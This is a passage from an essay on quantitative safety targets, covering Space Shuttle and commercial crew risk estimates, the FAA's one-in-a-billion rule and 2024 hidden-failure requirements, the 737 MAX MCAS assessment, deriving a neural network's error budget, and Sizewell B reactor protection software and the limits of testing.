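| A later estimate | 1 in 254 |
| Early 2000s | 1 in 123 |
| 2005, after Columbia | about 1 in 100 |
| At retirement in 2011 | 1 in 90 |

The Shuttle program lost two orbiters in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, it would have been about 1 in 11,000, and at management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, about one in a million. The engineers' estimate was evidently much more accurate than management's.

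Even they may have been too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied NASA's latest risk model to the Shuttle as it had been at each stage. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and it fell significantly only after each accident had revealed its main causes. Over the whole programme it fell almost tenfold. A newspaper report reproduced on collectSPACE, a space history site, gives the study's figures as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

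Those figures may be somewhat high, because they imply that the Shuttle had only about a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, which it did. But with 95% confidence, 24 safe flights exclude only a risk worse than about 1 in 8.5 per flight, so NASA's record before the Challenger launch was compatible with a risk of 1 in 9.

Hamlin's model also uses what NASA learned from both accidents. An analyst in 1981 wouldn't have known this and might have calculated a much lower risk in good faith.

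### A number for the Shuttle's successors

NASA wrote a reliability target into its contracts for the vehicles that replaced the Shuttle, Boeing's Starliner and SpaceX's Crew Dragon. The probability of "loss of crew", meaning the death or permanent disability of anyone on board during a mission, had to be no higher than 1 in 270. Aviation Week's *NASA Commercial Crew Risk Seen Higher Than Constellation* traces the figure to Constellation, NASA's earlier crewed programme. The target covers everything from launch to landing, including 210 days at the International Space Station, according to *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*.

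NASA limited the risk of particular phases of flight as well as the overall risk. In an interview quoted by Boing Boing (2011), Ed Mango, who ran the programme, gave separate limits of 1 in 500 for the ascent and the return. He didn't want a company to use an excellent ascent to justify protecting the crew less on the way down.

But the published figures are not fully consistent. Separate limits of 1 in 500 for launch and re-entry add up to 1 in 250, which exceeds the 1 in 270 limit for the whole mission. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* instead describes a single limit of 1 in 500 for launch and re-entry. If that limit covers both phases combined, it leaves about 1 in 590 for the seven months in orbit.

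Much of the difficulty lay in those months. *ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks* (Bergin, 2017) reports that NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was worried about damage from tiny meteoroids and orbital debris, and about recovering a crew from the ocean after an aborted launch. NASA had already changed the loss-of-crew value and the method of verification to measure how robust the design was to such impacts, according to the revision record in its requirements document (NASA, 2017).

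Showing from flights alone, with 95% confidence, that either vehicle met the target would have taken about 810 missions without a loss, so the case had to rest on analysis. A panel member called the loss-of-crew estimate the programme's "number one safety-related concern", and the panel doubted that either company would reach the required figures. A NASA manager expected the companies to meet the target or come close, which suggests that falling slightly short would not have ended the programme. Shortly before the test flights, both companies said they believed their vehicles could meet the target, according to *Commercial Crew Providers Believe They Now Meet NASA Safety Requirements*.

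Aviation Week noted that missing the target would not mean that the vehicles were unsafe. The first astronauts assigned to Crew Dragon told SpaceNews that they accepted the risks of a new spacecraft but didn't think a single number could express them. The usual comparison between the limit of 1 in 270 and the Shuttle's final 1 in 90 supports their caution, because it ignores the length of the missions. No Shuttle flight lasted even three weeks, and a spacecraft that stays in orbit for seven months has far longer to be hit by debris.

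## Airliners and the one-in-a-billion target

Crew Dragon's designers had to keep the chance of losing a crew below 1 in 270 per mission. The limit for airliners is much lower. A failure in an airliner's systems that could kill several people should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

The number goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, retraces the British regulators' reasoning in an appendix to its guidance for manufacturers, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the 1960s the regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that 10% of these came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, so a new aircraft should have fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to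 check this total proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, "failure condition" being the aviation term for a hazard that failures or errors bring about, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic conditions, each at the limit, their total probability would be three times what the British regulators intended. The FAA responds that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that aircraft designed to meet them and the other rules described below remain acceptably safe in service.

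### The severity scale

The permitted probability falls by a factor of 100 with each step in severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | FAA's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | Probable |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | Remote |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a few people other than the pilots seriously hurt or killed | 10⁻⁷ | Extremely remote |
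| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | Extremely improbable |

These targets tighten with severity, like those that came close to minimising expected harm in the example with three hazards. But they stop tightening at two deaths, so a failure that kills two people has the same limit as one that kills 400. For equal expected harm, the larger accident would have to be 200 times as rare.

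Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, and up to twice the limit for major ones. But if a failure matters only during landing, the manufacturer can't average its probability over the whole flight. A failure with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing would average 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour over a ten-hour flight and seem to meet the one-in-a-billion limit, but the FAA counts it as 5 × 10⁻⁹.

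"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. The numerical limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is less strict than that definition. If 5,000 aircraft of a type each fly 60,000 hours, or 300 million hours in total, a condition exactly at the limit has about a 26% chance of occurring at least once, and 100 such conditions would together cause about 30 accidents. The FAA therefore doesn't accept the number alone as sufficient, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not show compliance if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

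### Requirements that ignore probability

No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Suppose the aircraft would crash if a particular bolt broke, and the manufacturer calculates that this would happen once in 10 billion hours. That is ten times rarer than the numerical target requires, but the design still violates the single-failure rule. As under the reactor rule, failures with a shared cause count as one, and here the manufacturer has to show that any failures it counts separately are independent.

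A narrow exception covers failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree wouldn't happen. The manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to justify this exception. This restriction makes sense because nobody could confirm a rate like 10⁻⁹ by testing, and with a single part there is no backup if the calculation is wrong.

For some hazards, the FAA sets specific requirements instead of a probability target. Evacuations vary so much that the FAA hasn't been able to define suitable scenarios for calculating the failure probability of evacuation slides and emergency lights, so it requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations. For brakes, it requires that a single failure at most double the distance the aircraft needs to stop.

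Jammed flight controls get similar treatment. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that revised these requirements, calls it impractical to determine numerical probabilities for jams. The manufacturer must therefore assume that a rudder or other control surface has jammed in any position it normally reaches, and show that the aircraft can still fly and land. Jams just before touchdown are exempt if the manufacturer has reduced their risk as far as practical. After a jam, the combined probability of any further failures that would prevent a safe landing must be no more than 1 in 1,000.

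The numerical targets also don't cover design mistakes. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but an integrated one has too many possible states to test. For such systems the FAA accepts "development assurance", a set of planned checks on the requirements, the design and the finished product. These checks must be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse effects. For software, the severity scale therefore determines the rigor of the checks instead of an allowed failure rate.

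### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

A design in which a catastrophe requires two failures can meet both the single-failure rule and the one-in-a-billion target. But if one of those failures is hidden, such as a backup valve that has seized without triggering a warning, the aircraft may fly for months in a state where one more failure would be catastrophic. Until 2024, American regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying such a design.

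The FAA published the new rule on 27 August 2024, and it took effect a month later for new applications. Under section 25.1309(b)(5), if two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that

- adding further fault tolerance, such as a monitor or another backup, is impractical;
- once any one hidden failure has occurred, the average probability that subsequent failures complete the catastrophe is "remote", or about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour at most;
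- the hidden failures that could combine with each active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

The combination must still meet the 10⁻⁹ limit. In the simplest case, with one hidden and one active failure, its probability per hour is the chance that the hidden failure is present multiplied by the hourly rate of the active one. Each pair below comes to exactly 10⁻⁹, so the basic target alone would allow all four:

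| Chance that the hidden failure is present | Active failures per hour | Result under the new limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁸ | Fails, because the hidden failure is too likely |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | Passes |
| 1 in 1 million | 10⁻³ | Fails, because the active failure is too frequent |

In the top row, a tenth of the fleet at any time depends on the estimate for one component, which the single-failure rule is meant to prevent. In the bottom row, hardly any aircraft have the hidden failure, but the people on one that does face about a 1% chance of disaster on a ten-hour flight. A fleet-wide average conceals both problems. The new limits work partly like the floor that protected the maintenance crew.

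A manufacturer can keep the probability of a hidden failure low with frequent checks. If a backup valve seizes once in a million flight hours, checking it every 1,000 hours keeps the probability that it has seized at or below 1 in 1,000. This figure is the failure rate multiplied by the full interval, which gives the probability just before a check, when it is highest. The earlier calculation for a relief valve used half the interval. Necessary checks now go into the aircraft's mandatory maintenance limits, but the FAA prefers automatic monitoring that alerts the pilots immediately.

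The rule took more than a decade to develop. An advisory group recommended consistent criteria in 2010, European regulators adopted them in January 2020, and the FAA proposed its own version in December 2022. The FAA's proposal applied a limit of 1 in 1,000 to every significant hidden failure. The avionics maker Garmin objected that this could be burdensome because the limit would apply even where three, four or five failures had to combine. The FAA then kept the strict limit only for pairs of failures. For other combinations, manufacturers must eliminate hidden failures where practical and otherwise minimise how long they last. Meeting the 1-in-1,000 limit is one acceptable way to show this.

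### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another MAX 8, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down.

Boeing had fitted the 737 with larger engines that tended to pitch the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

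*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating unintentionally. Boeing classified this hazard as "major" in normal flight, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. In choosing this classification, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedure they had memorised for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed assumptions of this kind, and Boeing used them for all its models.

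The classification then determined how much protection MCAS needed:

| | If "major" | If "catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted rate per flight hour | About 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻⁹ |
| May one failed sensor cause it? | Yes | No |

So the assumption about pilots removed the need for a second sensor, but it meant relying on pilots as a very reliable safeguard. If a faulty activation happens once in 100,000 hours, pilots can fail to recover from at most 1 in 10,000 of them without crashes exceeding the catastrophic limit. HSE usually assumes that operators fail 1 time in 10. Suppose 300 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year. At the "major" limit, they would have about nine faulty activations a year, and if pilots mishandled one in ten, there would be nearly one crash a year.

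Boeing tested how pilots reacted in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating the sensor fault that could cause the movement. In the real aircraft, the false sensor reading that moved the stabiliser also made the captain's control column shake, warning that the wing was about to stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots in the air therefore had to work out which of several simultaneous problems mattered most, which the simulator tests had not required.

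On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the captain cut off power to the stabiliser, and the crew landed safely. The next crew countered more than 20 activations without using the cutoff switches and then lost control. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the switches were back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS moved the stabiliser again. The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

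Indonesia's investigators reached a similar conclusion. They called the assumptions about the crew "incorrect and inconsistent with the FHA classification of Major", as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. In an FHA, or functional hazard assessment, the manufacturer lists hazards and rates their severity. The investigators also criticised the dependence on one sensor, Boeing's failure to tell pilots about MCAS, and a broken alert that should have shown that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) quotes Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, who thought the Indonesian report confirmed both an unsafe design and inadequate FAA oversight.

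According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing's design problems alone would not have caused the accident. But most of those factors could matter only because one bad sensor could start the sequence. NASA had put the Shuttle's booster joint in the most serious category and then waived the requirement, whereas MCAS needed no waiver because its category was too low for the single-failure rule to apply.

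Boeing made its mistake before calculating any probabilities, when it judged what would happen if the sensor failed. A more accurate failure rate for the sensor would not have helped much, because a rate of one false reading in a million hours would have met the "major" limit by an even wider margin, and the design would still have had one sensor.

The crashes changed how manufacturers must justify such judgements. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that, during the review of the redesigned MCAS, Boeing had to explain how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft related to those for individual systems. A 2020 law required the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should also consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all, and should not rely on pilots in place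 of adequate design.

But the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If pilots can recognise the warnings and the necessary actions don't overload them, the manufacturer may assume that they will act correctly, which amounts to setting their error rate at zero in the calculation. In 2019 the NTSB argued that more rigorous methods for checking such assumptions probably existed, and recommended that the FAA develop and require them. Even a rough error rate such as 1 in 100 would have shown that MCAS needed more protection.

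### From an aircraft's target to a neural network's

Development assurance isn't enough for a neural network that recognises objects. A rigorous development process can show that programmers implemented the learning method correctly, but a correctly built network will still misread some images.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive a network's permitted error rate from the requirements for the aircraft. As with other software, the network's mistakes are systematic, so its probability of failure is the chance that it receives an image it gets wrong.

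Pai's example is a system that helps pilots during taxiing. A network searches images from a forward-facing camera for "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the crew if the aircraft is approaching a restricted area. The full system could also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out. The pilots are still supposed to see the sign themselves, so a faulty alert counts as minor and may happen up to 10⁻³ times per flight hour.

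The derivation then goes down level by level:

1. A four-hour flight at 10⁻³ per hour would allow 4 × 10⁻³ failures per flight. Pai adopts an earlier safety assessment of the system that gives the sign detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, a tenth of that amount.
2. The aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so the detector may miss each with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴.
3. The detector gets 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. It reports a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses it in 7 or more.
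4. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. This sum reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten is therefore good enough, provided its mistakes are independent.

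The result depends on the formula as well as the inputs. The earlier assessment used a different approximation, required only 5 detections out of 12, and allowed the network to miss up to 19% of images. Under Pai's formula, a detector at that 19% limit would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the permitted rate.

The independence assumption is weak here, as it was for the pumps and sensors in earlier sections. The 12 images show the same sign from the same direction within a few seconds. If low sun hides it in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. Suppose that on 1 approach in 1,000 the glare makes the network miss the sign in every image. Its miss rate per image rises only from 10% to about 10.1%, but it now misses more than 1 sign in 1,000, five times the limit.

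The same assumption can make a network look good enough for the most dangerous tasks. If the miss rate fell to 2% per image, the formula would give a failure probability of just under one in a billion per sign. But if glare made the network miss the sign in all 12 images on only one approach in a million, the actual probability would be about 1,000 times as high.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but defends assuming independence as a way to set requirements, not to verify them. Engineers would have to test the finished detector on realistic sequences, against the limits for both whole approaches and single images. I think this defence works only if they do test whole approaches. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 would take about 15,000 representative approaches without a miss. That is feasible for a minor hazard, but a limit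 of 10⁻⁹ would require about 3 billion.

For the error rate per image, Pai calculates how much test data would be enough. The number of independent samples *n* must satisfy

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) ÷ (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true error rates, and *δ* is the permitted chance that the difference is larger. Pai chooses *ε* = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and *δ* = 0.001, which gives 26,393 images. Halving *ε* would require four times as many. The images also have to be representative of the airports, weather and light the aircraft will encounter, and they have to be independent, so 12 frames from one approach can't count as 12 samples.

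The example leaves out several ways to fail. Pai assumes that the camera works, that nothing else in view resembles the sign, and that the data reach the network uncorrupted. The requirements also don't yet limit false alarms, which Pai says makes them too optimistic.

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued a second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which proposes linking a neural network's performance to the aircraft's safety targets. According to Pai, the paper does not explain how to derive valid performance requirements from those targets. Two industry committees that include aviation regulators, SAE G-34 in the United States and EUROCAE WG-114 in Europe, were jointly drafting a standard but had not published it when Pai wrote in 2025. Pai expected that learned components would eventually have to meet both a permitted failure probability and a prescribed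 level of rigour in development.

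## Software that shuts down a reactor

A computer shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, when the plant's instruments show a dangerous fault. The station has generated electricity since February 1995 and is Britain's only working pressurised water reactor, according to the national nuclear regulator (ONR, 2025). Before the station could start, its owner, Nuclear Electric, had to convince inspectors that the software would shut down the reactor when needed. The permitted failure probability was much higher than an airliner's, but experts disagreed about how much evidence was enough.

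### Two protection systems

The Sizewell B reactor has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary system without computers. A minister told the British Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary one against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes four channels in each system, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. Each system can therefore still shut down the reactor if two of its channels are broken, and a false alarm in one channel can't cause a shutdown.

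Voting works well against random failures. If each channel's electronics failed independently on 1 demand in 100, three or more would fail together on about 4 demands in a million. But the four primary channels run identical copies of the software, so a programming mistake that makes one channel fail will probably make them all fail.

The required figures appear in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised British nuclear safety officials. The plant's safety case, the structured argument that it was safe enough to operate, needed a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand from the primary system and a stricter 10⁻⁴ from the simpler, hard-wired secondary system.

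The second system covers the faults that occur most often. If the two systems fail independently, a fault that occurs once in ten years goes unprotected once in 100 million years. With the primary system alone, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 years goes unprotected once in 10 million years.

### What the regulator would credit

British nuclear regulators limit the reliability that a designer may claim, whatever the calculation shows. The limit for redundant systems without diversity was a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand. In 1991 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, set a limit of 10⁻⁴ for software-based protection because it judged that nobody could practicably demonstrate 10⁻⁵ with the techniques available. Sizewell B needed only 10⁻³, which left a margin of a factor of ten.

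Even the 10⁻⁴ figure was conditional. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) gives the regulator's account of a "special case procedure" for systems of this kind, used where the usual ways of justifying a component didn't work. The procedure required several separate kinds of evidence. According to a minister's 1991 summary in Hansard (*Sizewell B*), the inspectors wanted excellent production, an independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing from prototype to production.

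Nuclear Electric put about as much effort into checking the software as the developer put into producing it. Programmers wrote most of the code in PL/M-86, under rules that banned error-prone practices. Analysts then examined it with MALPAS, a tool that analyses a program without running it. French analysts used the same tool on one function of their own reactor software. They derived the equations that the code implemented and compared them with the specification.

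Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, also cites a Nuclear Electric method for showing that the source code matched the contents of the memory chips. Without that step, an error introduced by the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, could go undetected. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software at Hinkley Point* (2020) reports that the engineering firm Atkins would continue the approach, using MALPAS on Britain's next large reactors, and expected the work to include its biggest formal proof with the tool so far.

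Engineers also tested the system by running it. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme planned for the second half of 1992, in which equipment from Rolls-Royce and Associates would feed simulated signals to a representative set of the hardware. Each test took about five minutes on average.

The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that all this evidence supported 10⁻³. Others wanted tests drawn at random to match the demands expected in real operation, which would have let them estimate the failure probability directly. They wanted more confidence in the same figure, not a lower figure. Littlewood and colleagues found no objective basis for deciding whether that extra confidence was necessary.

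The study group's report recommends measured reliability as one part of the evidence for reactor protection software. But the appendix on British regulation in the same report says that no such measurement had yet been proven well enough to be definitive, so assessments had to rely mainly on qualitative evidence.

### What testing can prove

Suppose a program fails on each demand with probability *p*. If testers draw *n* demands independently from those the program will meet in service, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the upper limit on *p* is

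*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which gives Littlewood and colleagues' figures of 4,600 demands for 10⁻³ and 46,000 for 10⁻⁴. The table assumes 95% confidence and five minutes per test, as at Sizewell B.

| Claimed failure probability per demand | Demands without a failure | Testing time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 104 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 2.9 years |
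| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 29 years |

The regulator's limit of 10⁻⁴ is therefore close to the best that testing could support at a reasonable cost. Real operation provides evidence much more slowly, because French reactors of the period each shut down automatically only about once a year. At that rate, 30 years without a failure would show only that the failure probability was below about 1 in 10.

If the program fails once and engineers leave it unchanged, the total number of test demands needed to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ rises to about 47,000. If they correct the fault, they have a different program and, strictly, have to start testing again.

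The tests also have to resemble real demands, in the right proportions, and someone has to judge every result correctly. This is feasible for a reactor because engineers know the possible demands and roughly how often each occurs. But they can still be wrong about which demands are possible. The Ariane 5 rocket failed because software reused from Ariane 4 encountered launch conditions that its designers had not planned for. No number of tests based on Ariane 4 flights would have revealed this.

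Testers may also worry that random demands won't run every part of the code. REF 2021, a summary of research at the University of Bristol, reports that John May, Silke Kuball and Gordon Hughes found a way to design tests that meet both a reliability target and traditional coverage criteria.

For an airliner's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, the same formula gives 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

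Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) argued that statistical methods could not avoid this problem. Engineers sometimes estimate reliability from how the gaps between failures lengthen as they correct faults, but for life-critical software that method also needs far too much testing. They also can't simply multiply the failure rates of two separately written programs to get the failure rate of the combined system, because that assumes the programs fail independently. Confirming independence at such low rates would take about as much testing as measuring the combined system.

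Bev Littlewood, who chaired the 1998 study group, and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine a starting opinion with new evidence. An assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure should expect an even chance of another *t* hours without one. In the simplest version of the model, to expect an even chance of a million more hours after a 1,000-hour test, the assessor would need to have believed before the test that the software had an even chance of surviving 999,000 hours, so almost all the confidence would come from the starting opinion.

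### Ways around the limit

One reply is to use the starting opinion, but cautiously. Suppose that code analysis leaves an assessor 90% sure that a program contains no fault that any demand could trigger. For the remaining 10%, the assessor doesn't guess the failure probability but takes whichever value of *p* makes the final answer worst. After *n* tests without a failure, the chance of failure on the next demand is then at most the largest value of

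0.1 × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

With 4,600 tests, this comes to about 1 in 117,000. An assessor who started by treating every failure probability as equally likely would get about 1 in 4,600 from the same tests, so the analysis improves the result by a factor of 25. If the assessor is only 50% sure that the program has no fault, the result is 1 in 16,500.

The weak point is the claimed 90% chance of perfection. Littlewood and colleagues say that even surprisingly small programs must be assumed to contain design faults, and such a claim about a large program would deserve suspicion. The claim is easier to defend for a very small program.

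Another reply is to have two teams write the program separately. But both teams tend to get the harder demands wrong. Suppose each program fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and all its failures fall within the hardest 1% of demands, where it fails 1 time in 10. If the two programs fail independently on those hard demands, both fail on 1 in 10,000 of all demands, not the 1 in a million you would get by multiplying their overall failure rates. Adding the second program makes failure ten times less likely, which matches the rule of thumb that Littlewood and colleagues draw from experiments.

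Boeing considered using separately written versions of the flight-control software for its 777 but built only one. It doubted that the gain in reliability would outweigh the added complexity, and thought three teams of developers and three of checkers would be very hard to manage. An aircraft in flight also has no equivalent of a reactor shutdown to fall back on when the versions disagree.

A backup simple enough to prove correct avoids much of this difficulty. Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) analysed a pair of channels in which the second, simpler one may have no design faults. Suppose the complicated channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one has a design fault. Even if a faulty simple channel failed every time the complicated one did, the chance of both failing on a given demand would be at most 1 in 100,000. This calculation doesn't require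 two imperfect programs to fail independently, but it does require the doubts about the two channels to be unrelated. Random hardware failures also have to be added.

Sizewell B's hard-wired system follows this principle. The 1998 study group thought the case for such a backup should rest on its simplicity, which makes some kinds of design fault unlikely, rather than on a claim of statistical independence. A mistaken specification can still cause both systems to fail.

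British practice still includes hard-wired backups. In its assessment of a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce, ONR treats a hard-wired protection system as good practice. In that design, the hard-wired system is in safety class 1 and the main protection system is in class 2.

### Methods of work in place of measurement

IEC 61508 lists techniques for specifying, designing, coding and testing software, and recommends more of them, and more strongly, as the SIL rises. It uses these lists in place of a measured failure rate for software, so a target for protection on demand becomes a list of required work, much like assigning safeguards against programming mistakes.

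Aviation does this without giving the software a failure rate. DO-178B, the American standard in force in the 1990s, sorted software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have. A program whose failure could destroy the aircraft was level A, which had the strictest rules for testing, reviews, change control and independent checking. The standard summarised its requirements in a table of more than 60 objectives. Engineers also had to trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests, so that nothing in the specification was left out.

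If an FAA inspector found a fault, the FAA treated it as a sign of weakness in the process and expected the company to correct the process as well as the fault. Some engineers went further and said the target for software should be zero failures, supported by a non-statistical argument. The study group understood this to be the view of the Boeing staff it met.

The main objection is that no measurements connect the methods with the failure rates. Littlewood and colleagues found no independent evidence that DO-178B's objectives were necessary or sufficient for airworthy software, apart from the experience of people who used them. They said that relaxing such requirements generally has an unpredictable effect on reliability. So a SIL 3 certificate may show that a company followed the SIL 3 methods without showing that its software fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000.

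The available data are a reason for caution. The study group reproduced records of off-the-shelf software used in industry. Most of this software fell short of SIL 2, and much of it fell short of SIL 1. Some programs barely improved over many years, partly because their makers kept adding functions. The comparison is rough because some failures were harmless and others probably went unreported. The records also come from ordinary commercial practice, so they don't show what the strict methods achieve.

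The record of aircraft software is much better. The study group cites programs that ran for years in hundreds of aircraft without failing, which suggests that strict development can produce very reliable code. But a new program differs from the old ones, and often the development methods have changed too. At the looser SILs, researchers could test the link between methods and reliability by building programs with different methods and measuring how often they fail, because 300 demands are enough to check a failure probability of 10⁻² per demand. At SIL 4, they would face the same limits on testing that made the methods necessary.

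Reviews, code analysis and tests are still worth requiring because they find faults, even if nobody can say how much each lowers the failure probability. Treating the result as a number is harder to justify. French regulators avoided doing so in the 1990s, when the electricity company EDF persuaded their technical advisers that nobody could produce meaningful reliability figures for safety software. Their risk assessments left software out, and they relied on design rules, checks of the development process and a different backup system.

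Leaving software out of a risk assessment makes the plant look safer than it is, but using the regulator's limit as the software's failure probability can also distort the results. If an analyst enters a cautious 10⁻⁴ for the software and realistic figures for the pumps and valves, the software may appear to be the plant's largest source of risk only because its figure is cautious. A research report for ONR found that analysts lacked guidance on producing best-estimate figures, which would avoid this.

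EDF Energy, which now operates Sizewell B, still uses both kinds of evidence. EDF Energy (2024) describes one "leg" of a safety justification that checks how the manufacturer developed a product, based on IEC 61508, and another in which the plant's owner or its agent tests and analyses the product for its particular use. Statistical testing is one option for the second leg.

### When the argument is wrong

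An argument that software fails once in a billion hours may itself contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about very small risks in general, with the safety of a particle collider as their main example. If *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(failure) = P(failure given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(failure given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose an argument, if sound, would establish a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the failure probability would be 10⁻³ if it were. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the overall failure probability, and the case where it is wrong contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is therefore about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the claimed figure, and improving the claim to 10⁻¹² would hardly change it. To reduce the second contribution to 10⁻⁹, the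 chance of a mistake would have to be one in a million.

The chance that the argument is wrong matters much less for a modest claim. If an argument for 10⁻³ has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and the software would then fail on 1 demand in 10, the total probability of failure per demand is about 2 × 10⁻³, or twice the claim. This is another reason for a limit like the British one.

The figures for a wrong argument are guesses. A gap in a proof doesn't create a fault in the program, so the software may still work perfectly well, but the failed argument is no longer evidence that it does. Testing can provide some of that evidence. Suppose 30,000 representative demands without a failure justify using a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand even if the proof is wrong. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong proof, the second term falls to 10⁻⁷ per demand, much less than either the proof or the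 tests could support alone.

Combining separate arguments helps only if they don't share the same mistakes. Code analysis and tests with simulated demands, for example, can both miss a requirement missing from the specification. Littlewood and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to formally define independence between such arguments, or "legs", and recommended research on the problem.

### Learned components

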